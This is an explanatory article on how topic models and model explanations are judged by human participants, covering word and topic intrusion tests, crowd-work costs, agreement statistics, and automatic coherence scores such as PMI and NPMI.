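# Human judgments as evaluation metrics for machine-learning models: topic coherence and interpretability

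## Topics, explanations and the people who judge them

Human evaluation of interpretability tests whether people can make sense of a machine-learning model's output. It applies to outputs that are of little use unless people can understand them, such as the themes a topic model finds in a collection of texts, or an explanation of a model's prediction. In a typical test, paid participants answer short questions online, and researchers turn the answers into a score for the model. Because these tests take time and money, researchers have also devised formulas meant to produce roughly the same scores without human participants. Researchers have long disagreed about how well those formulas work.

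### What a topic model produces

A topic model finds a set of topics in a collection of unlabelled documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over all the words in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics in some proportion.

The classical topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) fitted an LDA model with 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press news articles. One topic gave its highest probabilities to *new*, *film*, *show*, *music*, *movie* and *play*, and another to *million*, *tax*, *program*, *budget* and *billion*. The algorithm produces only the probabilities, and the researchers named these topics "Arts" and "Budgets" themselves. They then ran the model on an article they had not used to fit it, about a $1.25 million gift from the Hearst Foundation to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera,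 the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. The model represented the article as a mixture of four topics, which they had named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education".

A topic may be a list of twenty thousand probabilities, so people read only its top words, the five to fifteen most probable, and guess from these what the topic is about. This can be hard. The fifteen top words of the Education topic begin with *school*, *students*, *schools*, *education* and *teachers*, but they also include *Haiti* and the names of two Haitian presidents of the late 1980s, *Manigat* and *Namphy*. Most readers would probably still say "education", with some hesitation. Coherence is the degree to which a topic's top words bring one recognisable category to a reader's mind. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, call it an "intangible sense" and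 decline to formalise it further.

LDA treats each document as if a random process had generated it. The process first draws the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, hence the name. For each word, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means working backwards from the documents to the topics and proportions that would best account for them. The researcher fixes the number of topics in advance, and the model ignores word order. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (Jiang, Liu and Fisher, 2026) gives the example of "a dog eats a donut" and "a donut eats a dog", which count as the same text.

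Later models find topics in other ways. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (Wu, Nguyen and Luu, 2024) describes a basic neural topic model in which a neural network compresses each document into topic proportions and then tries to rebuild the document's words from them. Embedding-based models such as BERTopic use a pretrained language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then look for clusters. As Jiang and colleagues explain, BERTopic puts each document into at most one cluster and chooses topic words that are frequent inside the cluster and rare outside it. Clustering by meaning can group "low pay" with "low wage", a connection that a model that only counts words may miss. All these models still give the reader a short ranked list of words, so the same human test can be used for each of them.

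### Held-out likelihood

Early on, researchers scored topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents that weren't used to fit it. Working through the arithmetic shows what this score leaves out.

The probability of a word in a document is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share of the document times the word's probability in that topic. Suppose a document is 60% Arts and 40% Education, that Arts gives *film* a probability of 0.020 and *school* 0.001, and that Education gives *film* 0.001 and *school* 0.030. Then *film* has probability 0.6 × 0.020 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0124 in this document, and *school* has 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.030 = 0.0126. (In practice, the shares for a new document are unknown and must be estimated or averaged over.) If the hidden document consisted only of the words *film school*, its likelihood would be the product of these two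 probabilities.

Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, which for a set of hidden documents is

exp( −(sum of the log probabilities of the documents) / (total number of words) ).

For *film school* this comes to 80 (lower is better), which means the model's uncertainty about each word equals that of a choice among 80 equally likely words.

If a single jumbled topic that gave *film* 0.0124 and *school* 0.0126 replaced the arts and education topics, the perplexity would still be 80, whatever the jumbled topic's top words were. Across a large collection, the single topic would fit worse than the two separate ones, because documents mix arts and education in different proportions. Likelihood therefore somewhat favours topics whose words belong together, but it depends only on each word's total probability, summed across topics. In a footnote to their definition of topics, Blei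 and colleagues made "no epistemological claims" for them beyond their use in representing probabilities of words. Many users still treated topics as meaningful. When Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed topics to people in *Reading Tea Leaves*, models with better likelihood often had topics that people found harder to make sense of.

Wu and colleagues add two practical reasons why perplexity has fallen out of favour. Models approximate the likelihood in different ways, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Also, hardly anyone uses a topic model to generate new documents, because users want to know what is in the documents they have.

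### Explanations of a prediction

People in these tests also judge explanations. The terms in this area are loose, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) usefully defines a model's interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone, and an explanation as a justification of what the model did, which may take several forms.

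A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists *sneeze* and *headache* as evidence for the prediction and *no fatigue* as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the input with some parts removed and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the sum's weights as the explanation.

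They also describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Such a list, produced by LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words like *Posting* and *Host*. The word *Posting* appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class, an accident of the data that would not carry over to other texts. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but anyone who knows English can see it from the list.

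An explanation by examples points to other cases instead of to parts of the input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if the model had been trained without a given example. Retraining the model once per example would take far too long, so they estimate the change from the curvature of the training loss. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the idea to a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the model correctly answered that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows. The training examples that most supported this answer included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward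 caps on price". A reader may notice how many words the paired sentences share and begin to suspect that the model answers "follows" whenever the words overlap, which highlighting single words in the test sentence would hardly have suggested.

An explanation can fail by being unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computes, or, separately, by being implausible, meaning that people find it unconvincing. Han and colleagues tested faithfulness without human judges. When they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model, its confidence fell by 11.6% on average, compared with almost no change when they removed a random 10%. A test like this cannot show whether a person reading the examples learns anything from them.

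### Crowd work

Most of the people in these studies are crowd workers. They sign up on a crowd-work platform, a website where researchers post small jobs, and do the jobs for a fee, usually without special training. A worker reads the instructions and perhaps an example or two, then answers a series of similar questions by clicking. The researcher has several people answer each question because any one of them may be careless or have unusual judgment.

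Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eight workers completed each ten-question job, and each earned between 7 and 15 cents for it, so eight answers to one question cost at most 12 cents. Twelve years later, Hoyle and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and paid them $2.50 or $3 for a survey that took a median of 8 to 9 minutes. They wanted at least fifteen people per topic because they had calculated that eight were too few to detect meaningful differences between models.

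Some material is too specialized for the general public to judge. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) hired ten philosophy undergraduates to judge topics from eight journals in the philosophy of science.

### Chance, rank and agreement

A few statistics turn up in nearly every study of this kind.

The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing. In word intrusion, people look for an intruder, a word that doesn't belong among a topic's top words. The chance level is about 17% for a list of six words and 20% for a list of five, so raw scores from the two designs are not directly comparable. Small groups can also score far from the chance level by luck. If eight people guess blindly at a six-word list, three or more of them will pick the intruder about one time in seven, making the topic look better than it is.

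Rank correlation measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. For example, people might rank five topics A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, while a formula ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between each item's two ranks. With *n* items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Four topics are out by one place here, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau uses pairs of items. The two lists agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two (A with B, and D with E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with values near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Because they can differ on the same data, a rho from one study should not be compared with a tau from another. Neither depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a formula can score two topics far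 apart when people find them almost equally good without lowering either coefficient, as long as the order is right.

Agreement between human judges needs a correction for chance. Suppose two people sort 100 topics into "good" and "bad", each calls 90 of them good, and they give the same answer on 90 topics. Two people who said "good" at random 90% of the time would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of topics. Fleiss' kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. It works for any fixed number of judges per item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and comes to 0.45 on the same answers. It is more flexible than kappa because it handles missing answers and ordered scales, on which ratings of 1 and 3 should count as a larger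 disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some studies also use a rank correlation to measure agreement between judges. Hoyle and colleagues compared each person's scores with the average of everyone else's and got a mean Spearman correlation of 0.75. Figures like that show that people are responding to something in common, but not what it is. Judges may agree because a topic is coherent, or because they all know the same words and have trouble with the same rare ones.

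Researchers make many practical choices using computed scores alone. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the team used the language model GPT-4o to sort 214,646 claims into topics. They chose eight topics because the curves of two automatic coherence scores, which are computed from how often words occur together, bend at that point. Eight may not be the number that made the most sense to readers, though. In their study of philosophy journals, Prouteau and colleagues found that such scores did not always match people's success at word intrusion. This raises the questions of what a person's answer to one of these tasks measures and when a computed score can replace it.

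## Intrusion tests for topics

People often find a theme in random words. *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) tested this with lists of five words drawn at random from a collection of news articles. Crowd workers said whether each list was about sports, business, entertainment or none of these. The right answer was always "none", but the workers got only 10% of the lists right. Their most common mistake was "sports", perhaps because one word such as *football* was enough to suggest it. A researcher who asks people what a topic is about may therefore get an answer even when the topic has no theme.

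An intrusion test avoids this problem by giving people a question with a right answer. The researcher inserts an item that doesn't belong into a model's output and counts how many people find it, which should be easy if the rest of the output is coherent. Chang and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2009. Word intrusion uses the top words of a single topic, and topic intrusion uses the topics a model assigns to a document.

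### Word intrusion

For each question, Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, shuffled the six words and asked workers which one did not belong. In their example *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people readily pick *apple*. The words *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* have no common theme, so people have to guess.

The intruder must be improbable in the topic under test, because a probable word might belong to the theme. If the intruder among the animals were *sheep*, nobody could find it, and a good topic would get a bad score. The intruder must also be probable in some other topic of the same model. Most words are improbable in any given topic simply because they are rare, and a rare word would stand out whether or not the other five words made sense together.

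The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of workers who pick the planted word:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of workers, iₛ is the word that worker s picked, and ω is the planted intruder. The term 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 if worker s picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight workers pick the intruder, model precision is 7/8 = 0.875. A worker guessing at random has a 1/6 chance of picking the intruder, so eight workers guessing at random would get seven or more correct answers about once in 41,000 tries.

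One topic that LDA found in a collection of *New York Times* articles had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers identified a real flaw in the topic when they picked *taxis*, one of its own words, as the intruder. At most one worker can have picked the planted intruder, so the topic's model precision was 0.125 or less, below chance. Another topic from the same model, consisting of *artist*, *exhibition*, *gallery*, *museum* and *painting*, got a high score.

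The *taxis* topic also shows how crude the measure can be. Most readers could call this topic "Congress" and ignore the odd word, but it scored no better than a topic with no theme. Model precision depends only on the number of correct answers, so seven votes for *taxis* and seven votes scattered over the topic's five words would give the same score, although a researcher could learn what was wrong only from the votes for *taxis*.

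Some of the difficulty comes from words with multiple meanings. Chang and colleagues looked up the displayed words in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and found that topics whose words had more senses tended to score lower. The effect was modest, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.235.

Before fitting the models, the researchers also removed all proper nouns, because workers in early trials needed too much general knowledge to spot the intruders. This step would have removed the names of the two Haitian presidents from the Education topic described earlier. Researchers who keep names in the text may therefore get topics that are harder to judge than the ones in this experiment.

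The researchers told workers to judge words by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. After answering, workers could see the planted intruder, which was presented as another user's choice to make the task more engaging. In small trials, this feedback did not bias people's answers.

### Topic intrusion

A topic can consist of closely related words and still poorly describe the documents the model assigns it to. In the topic intrusion task, Chang and colleagues showed workers the title and first 500 characters of a document along with four topics, each shown as its top eight words. Three were the model's most probable topics for that document. The fourth, the intruder, was chosen at random from the topics with low probability for that document. Workers clicked on the one they thought did not belong.

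The researchers could have counted correct answers again, but they wanted a score that distinguished small disagreements with the model from large ones. A worker who rejects a topic that makes up 2% of a document, according to the model, disagrees with it less than a worker who rejects a topic that makes up half. Their score, the topic log odds, compares the weight of the true intruder with the weight of the topic that each worker chose:

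TLO = (1/S) Σₛ [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen by worker s)]

Here θ is the model's estimate of a topic's share of the document, and the logarithm is natural. A correct answer adds zero, and a wrong answer adds a negative number, which is further below zero when the rejected topic has more weight. The best possible score is therefore 0.

Suppose the true intruder has a weight of 0.01 and two of eight workers choose a topic with a weight of 0.10. Each wrong answer contributes log(0.01/0.10) = −2.30 and the six correct answers contribute 0, so the topic log odds are 2 × (−2.30)/8 ≈ −0.58. If the two workers had chosen a topic with a weight of 0.50, the score would have been about −0.98. Blind guessing has no fixed score, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the topic weights the model assigns to the document.

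In a 50-topic LDA model of Wikipedia, the article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored close to 0, the best possible score. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom because the workers' judgments of which topics belonged to it differed from the model's assignments. A low score like this may mean that the model divided the article badly among topics, or that the article's opening does not give people enough information to judge its topics.

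### Did better likelihood mean better topics?

Chang and colleagues used the two tests to compare three topic models: LDA, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) and the correlated topic model (CTM). pLSI is an older method that fits each document's topic proportions separately, with no assumption about how they vary across documents. CTM is a variant of LDA that takes into account that some topics tend to appear together.

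Chang and colleagues fitted each kind of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, producing 18 fitted models. They set aside a fifth of the documents to measure held-out likelihood. They tested 50 topics and 100 documents from each fitted model, with eight workers answering each question, for a total of 7,200 answers about words and 14,400 about documents. At the rates they paid, the answers would have cost between about $150 and $325.

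CTM generally predicted the held-out documents best, but it did worst on both human tests. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases. Within each kind of model, average model precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. Chang and colleagues concluded that improving a model's likelihood often makes it less interpretable.

The evidence for such a trade-off has several weaknesses. CTM had the best held-out likelihood in only three of the six comparisons. LDA did best in both comparisons with 50 topics, and pLSI did best with 150 topics on the *Times* articles. Even CTM's largest lead in likelihood was modest. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its perplexity works out at about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for LDA and 1,695 for pLSI. CTM's lead was clearer on another measure of prediction, the average rank a model gives to the words that occur in a held-out document. It came first on that measure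 in five of the six comparisons.

The trend within each kind of model is based on only three points per collection, each from a model with a different number of topics. A model with 150 topics divides the same material more finely than one with 50. Chang and colleagues suggest that people find fine-grained topics less useful, which alone could explain the falling scores, regardless of any change in likelihood. Finer topics also resemble each other more closely, and an intruder from a similar topic is harder to spot.

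On topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI scored nearly the same at every number of topics. Only CTM's scores fell as its likelihood rose, so the negative relationship on this test comes from one of the three kinds of model.

The word intrusion test may also have been unfair to CTM. Chang and colleagues point out that this model finds correlated topics, so the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested. A good topic would then get a low score. This explanation is less convincing for topic intrusion, where CTM also did worst, because the intruder in that test is a topic with a low probability for the document under the model.

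CTM often predicted text better than LDA but got lower scores from people, which is a good reason not to choose a model by likelihood alone. The experiment does not establish that improving a model's likelihood makes its topics worse. Chang and colleagues write cautiously in their abstract that models with better likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics", but in their discussion they make the stronger claim that the traditional metrics are negatively correlated with their measures of topic quality.

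### Coherent topics that describe documents badly

Many later researchers kept word intrusion and dropped topic intrusion, assuming that a model with coherent topics was good overall. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, built a deliberately bad model to challenge this assumption. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, to sort the vocabulary into 100 clusters, and treated each cluster as a topic. They calculated a document's topic proportions by measuring its similarity to each cluster and scaling the results to add up to 1. Every document is at least slightly similar to every cluster, so all the topics ended up with nearly the same weight.

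The clusters look coherent, with one beginning *prohibited*, *forbid*, *prohibiting*, *prohibits*, *violated* and another *terrace*, *courtyard*, *staircase*, but these words are near-synonyms or variants of the same word and give little indication of what a document discusses. An LDA topic from the same study begins *oil*, *gas*, *drilling*, *gulf*, *spill*, which describes a subject that a news story might cover.

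Bhatia and colleagues compared the word clusters with LDA, CTM, HCA (an LDA variant that allows for words recurring in bursts within a document) and a neural topic model. They fitted each with 100 topics to Associated Press news articles and to the British National Corpus, a mixed collection of books, journals, letters and pamphlets. For topic intrusion, they showed workers the first three sentences of each document, with an option to read more, and ten top words per topic. They required the intruder to be probable in at least one other document, to avoid junk topics that anyone could reject. In a separate test, workers rated from 0 to 3 how well a document's most probable topic fitted it. The results for the Associated Press articles were as follows.

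| Model | Automatic coherence score | Workers who found the intruder topic | Topic log odds | Fit of top topic (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.16 | 84% | −0.78 | 1.26 |
| CTM | 0.07 | 64% | −1.04 | 0.96 |
| HCA | 0.14 | 60% | −2.09 | 0.95 |
| Neural topic model | 0.10 | 26% | −7.16 | 0.36 |
| Word clusters | 0.18 | 39% | −0.12 | 0.41 |

The word clusters had the best coherence score of the five models, but workers found the intruder only 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The clusters also had by far the best topic log odds, but a model can do well on that measure simply by giving topics nearly equal weights. Suppose a model gives the true intruder a weight of 0.0095 and the document's three most probable topics weights of 0.0105. A wrong answer then scores log(0.0095/0.0105) ≈ −0.10, and workers who clicked at random would average about −0.08, close to the perfect score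 of 0.

Bhatia and colleagues recommend counting the workers who find the intruder topic, as in word intrusion. This count ranks the models in almost the same order as the direct ratings do. The flaw also casts some doubt on the 2009 comparison, because a model with uneven weights loses more for the same mistakes than one with even weights. CTM did reasonably well in the newer study. On the British National Corpus, workers found its intruders as often as LDA's, 66% of the time, so its last place in 2009 may have had more to do with that experiment than with the model.

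Another weakness of topic intrusion is that workers may judge a document by its opening alone. One Associated Press story in the study was about the West Virginia lottery giving away prizes on its 28th birthday. Workers often rejected a topic that the model had reasonably assigned to the story, because the relevant passage came after the three sentences on their screens.

Bhatia and colleagues also trained a program to find the intruder topic, relying mainly on how well a topic's top words worked as a search query for the document. Researchers plant the intruders, so they can produce as many training examples as they like without paying anyone. The program's average scores for the models correlated with the human averages at 0.88 for the news articles and 0.87 for the British National Corpus. Each correlation covers only five models, two of them very poor, and the program and the workers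 often disagreed about individual documents.

### Asking for a second intruder

In word intrusion, a topic can get a perfect score even when one of its own top five words doesn't belong, because everyone picks the planted word if it fits even worse. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, showed workers the usual six words but asked them to pick two that did not belong. The first choice should be the planted word. The second choices should converge on one of the other five words if it is out of place, and scatter if all five belong together, since workers then have no good reason to prefer any of them.

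Morstatter and Liu measure the scatter of second choices with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share that went to word i. If eight workers all make the same second choice, the entropy is 0. If their choices split 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 over the five words, it is 2.25 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, the range of the published scores, where higher is better.

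They tried the task on 185 LDA topics from Wikipedia. The new score had almost no correlation with model precision (a Spearman correlation of 0.09). Workers found the planted word every time in *canada, canadian, north, ontario, http*, but the topic's new score was only 0.20, presumably because many of them chose *http* second. The topic *railway, station, road, line, route* also had perfect model precision, and its new score was 0.95.

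Some of the intruder words in this study were too easy to spot, such as *anagarika* in a railway topic and *bubblegrunge* in a topic about film and television. Most people would reject either word whatever the other words were. Chang and colleagues had wanted intruders that were probable in another topic to avoid this problem. Easy intruders push model precision towards its maximum, which may partly explain why it correlated so weakly with the new score.

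In their larger 2018 study, Morstatter and Liu applied both measures to topics from news articles and abstracts of European research grants. They added lists of random words as a control. These lists scored high on the new measure because people cannot agree on a second intruder when none of the words belong together, just as they cannot in a perfect topic. The measure is therefore useful only for topics that already have high model precision.

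It can also underrate a topic. In the topic *methods, data, information, analysis, large*, workers easily found the planted word *diesel*, and then all chose *large*. The topic scored 0 on the second choice, although most readers could easily say what it is about. As with *taxis*, a score of 0 may mean only that one word fits worse than the rest.

As another control in the 2018 study, the researchers made lists of words that occurred almost exclusively in one category, such as sports news. They expected these lists to score higher than any LDA topic, but the LDA topics had higher model precision. Morstatter and Liu think this happened because the intruders came from the same category as the other words and were hard to tell apart from them. The choice of intruder could also raise a score by chance, as when the random list *maps, resource, visual, manifestation, seem* scored high because many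 workers picked its intruder, *can*.

The same study introduced a measure called topic consensus, for collections whose documents already have categories. Workers see a topic's top 20 words and choose the category it belongs to, or say that none fits. The researchers compare the spread of these answers with the actual mix of categories among the documents where the topic occurs, and the score is 1 when the two match exactly. A topic that draws equally on business and sports news can therefore score well if workers' answers split the same way. Topic consensus checks whether the top words fairly represent the documents, which word intrusion cannot do. However, workers have to be able to recognise the categories. They often answered "none" for topics from the physical sciences, possibly because the vocabulary was so technical.

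### Testing word sets and labels

Social scientists often use topics as measurements, for instance of how much attention a politician pays to an issue. They have to name each topic, and their conclusions depend on the name being right. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, give the example of a topic with the top words *health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare*. A reader cannot tell from these words alone whether the topic is about health care in general or includes reproductive rights. A finding that women in Congress discuss it more than men would mean something different in each case.

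Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between 2018 and early 2021. Nineteen of the articles printed lists of topic words, but only four reported any statistic of model fit and five reported a check designed for their own topics, such as comparing a topic's rise and fall with outside events. Ying and colleagues wanted a test that was cheap enough for routine use and also checked the names given to topics.

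They used 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators for their trials. They fitted models with 10, 50, 100 and 500 topics, expecting the 500-topic model to be overfitted because the posts were so short. They also made a deliberately bad 10-topic model by stopping the fitting after a single step.

They first adapted the two tests from 2009. Their word intrusion test has four words from the topic and one intruder, as in *tax, payment, gun, spending, debt*. They drew the four words at random from the topic's top twenty, favoring more probable words, so that the result would depend less on which words came first. Both tests were often too hard for workers, which made it difficult to tell good models from bad ones.

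Their new task, random 4 word set intrusion, gives people more context. Workers see four sets of four words, three drawn from the top twenty words of one topic and one from another topic. In one example, the sets are *voting, nominee, court, confirmation*; *judge, supreme, rights, legal*; *citizens, nomination, decision, jury*; and *serve, veterans, overseas, fight*. Few people would be sure what *citizens, nomination, decision, jury* was about on its own, but next to the other sets it clearly belongs with the Supreme Court, and the set about veterans is the intruder.

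The new task also penalises a model for finding nearly the same topic twice, because the intruder may come from the duplicate. The 2009 version of word intrusion does not, because its intruder must be improbable in the topic being tested. Prouteau and colleagues have since proposed a separate task, Topic Word Mixing, to assess how distinct a model's topics are.

Ying and colleagues posted 500 questions for each model on each of the three tasks, and later posted the same questions again. The two rounds gave nearly identical results. On all three tasks, the barely fitted model scored worst and the 500-topic model scored below the 100-topic model. On the new task, workers found the intruder set nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model, compared with 25% expected by chance. A batch of 500 questions cost between $25 and $60 and took a few hours.

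Unlike the two adapted tests, the new task also ranked the five models in the same order as held-out likelihood. This may not contradict the 2009 result, because two of the five models were bad by design, one barely fitted and the other with far too many topics. Likelihood may be good at detecting failures like these and still be a poor way to choose between reasonable models. Ying and colleagues count the agreement with likelihood in favour of their task, which is an odd argument for a test meant to measure something that likelihood may miss.

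The test of the labels covered ten topics about domestic policy and ten about military and international affairs, with two sets of labels. Researchers who had read 50 documents per topic wrote the careful labels, and research assistants who had seen only lists of words wrote the cursory ones. For one topic, the careful label was "Student Loan/Debt" and the cursory one was "Economy". In the label intrusion task, workers read a post about domestic policy and picked the one label of four that did not fit. In the optimal label task, they picked the label that fit best.

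When the intruding label was also about domestic policy, workers found it 70.3% of the time with the careful labels and 49.0% with the cursory ones. When it was about military or international affairs, they found it 92.8% of the time with the careful labels and 93.9% with the cursory ones, so the easier version of the test did not distinguish good labels from mediocre ones. In the optimal label task, workers chose the right careful label 96.4% of the time when all three alternatives were about international or military affairs, and 78.8% when all three were about domestic policy. A researcher could rely on these labels to separate domestic from foreign policy, but would have to be more cautious about using them to separate student debt from the federal budget.

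The 50-topic model scored 61.6% on the adapted topic intrusion test, but Ying and colleagues say they cannot tell whether that is good or bad, or how it would compare with a score from a different collection of documents. Technical documents may produce low scores simply because they are hard to read. The researchers advise against a fixed pass mark and suggest comparing several models on the same documents.

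Ying and colleagues also raise a more basic problem with the original tests. They say that Chang and colleagues gave no evidence for their claim that the tests pick out the most meaningful models, and that it is unclear what such evidence would look like. The closest substitute may be the judgment of experts who know the documents well, but expert judgments are expensive to gather, and judgments about one collection may not apply to another.

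## Topic ratings and the automatic scores built to match them

A more direct way to measure coherence is to show people a topic's top words and ask how good the topic is. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) collected such ratings in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, a year after the first intrusion tests. They wanted human scores so that they could develop a formula to match them. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation already had formulas that tracked human judgment, which let them test systems on a large scale.

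### Rating topics on a three-point scale

Newman and colleagues fitted a 200-topic LDA model to 55,000 news articles and a 400-topic model to 12,000 books from the Internet Archive. They chose these collections because they expected the topics to vary in quality. Nine people rated 237 randomly chosen topics, each shown as its top ten words, on a scale from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). The raters were told to consider whether a topic was coherent, meaningful and interpretable, whether it resembled a subject heading, and whether they could easily label it. A topic was useful if a person could imagine using it in a search interface to find documents on a subject.

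All nine raters gave a 3 to *space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars* and to a topic from the books that begins *steam, engine, valve, cylinder, pressure*. All nine gave a 1 to *king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key* and to a topic that begins *soon, short, longer, carried, rest*. According to Newman and colleagues, the useless topics reflected stable patterns in the texts that meant nothing to a reader, and were not chance results of fitting the model.

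Ratings have no right answer, so the task has no built-in way to detect raters who are careless or see a theme in everything. Later studies added lists of random words as a check. In *The Sensitivity of Topic Coherence Evaluation to Topic Cardinality*, Lau and Baldwin (2016) discarded workers who rated such lists above 1 too often.

### Comparing a formula with the raters

To test an automatic coherence score, researchers compute it for every rated topic and correlate the results with the raters' combined scores. Because raters disagree, nobody expects a perfect correlation. Newman and colleagues used inter-rater agreement as the ceiling. For each of the nine raters, they computed Spearman's rho between that person's ratings and the median rating of the other eight, then averaged the results. The average was 0.79 for the news topics and 0.82 for the book topics.

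The researchers tried fifteen formulas. Nine measured how closely two words are connected in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Four used Wikipedia, for instance by comparing the links in two articles or counting how often two words occur near each other. The other two used Google, one of which counted how often a topic's top words appeared in the titles of the first 100 search results. The WordNet and Wikipedia formulas score pairs of words, so the researchers took the mean or median score of the 45 pairs that ten top words make.

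Pointwise mutual information (PMI), computed from word counts in Wikipedia, was the most consistent score. Its median correlated with the ratings at 0.78 on the news topics, almost the same as the agreement between raters. On the book topics, the median reached 0.74 and the mean 0.77. The count of Google titles did slightly better on news, at 0.80, but fell to 0.51 on books, whose topics contained fewer names and covered subjects less common on the web. Most of the WordNet formulas did poorly, especially on news, because WordNet has few proper names.

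The comparison with inter-rater agreement makes these results look better than they are. Inter-rater agreement measures how well one person's ratings match a group's, and one person's ratings contain a lot of random error. The formula's scores have no such error, and they are compared with the combined ratings of all nine people, in which much of the error cancels out. Suppose each rating is a topic's true coherence plus an independent error with half the variance of true coherence. One rater would then correlate with the average of the other eight at about 0.79, as in the news data, while a formula that captured true coherence perfectly would correlate with the average of all nine at about 0.97.

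Formulas can correlate with average human ratings more strongly than raters agree with one another. In *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics*, Aletras and Stevenson (2013) collected ratings of 300 topics, 100 each from *New York Times* articles, newsgroup messages and genomics papers. Staff and students from medicine and biomedical engineering rated the genomics topics. Their agreement was 0.54, but the best formulas correlated with their average ratings at 0.80. Inter-rater agreement is therefore better understood as the performance of a single human rater than as a ceiling for formulas. A formula that matches it can replace one rater, though not necessarily a panel of nine.

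### Pointwise mutual information

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Newman and colleagues estimated the probabilities from over two million Wikipedia articles, about a billion words. They slid a window ten words wide through the text, one word at a time. p(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If the words occur independently, p(a, b) equals p(a) times p(b), so the ratio is 1 and PMI is 0. PMI is positive if the words occur together more often than that, and negative if they do so less often. The topic's score is the average PMI over all pairs of its top words. Many later papers call it the UCI score.

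PMI has no fixed maximum. Two words that always occur together have p(a, b) = p(a) = p(b), so their PMI is −log p(a), which grows as the words get rarer. A pair of rare words can therefore score far higher than a pair of common words that are just as clearly related.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found this effect among topics from Wikipedia that people had given the top rating of 3. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, the PMI score was 0.61 for *cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor* but only 0.37 for *album, band, music, release, song*. The word *album* is about eleven times as common in Wikipedia as *cell*. With the normalised version of the score, the two topics got 0.59 and 0.56.

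### Normalised PMI

Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, divides PMI by the largest value it could have for a pair that occurs together that often:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / (−log p(a, b))

The result is 1 for words that only occur together and 0 for independent words, and it approaches −1 for words that never occur together. The topic's score is again the average over all pairs.

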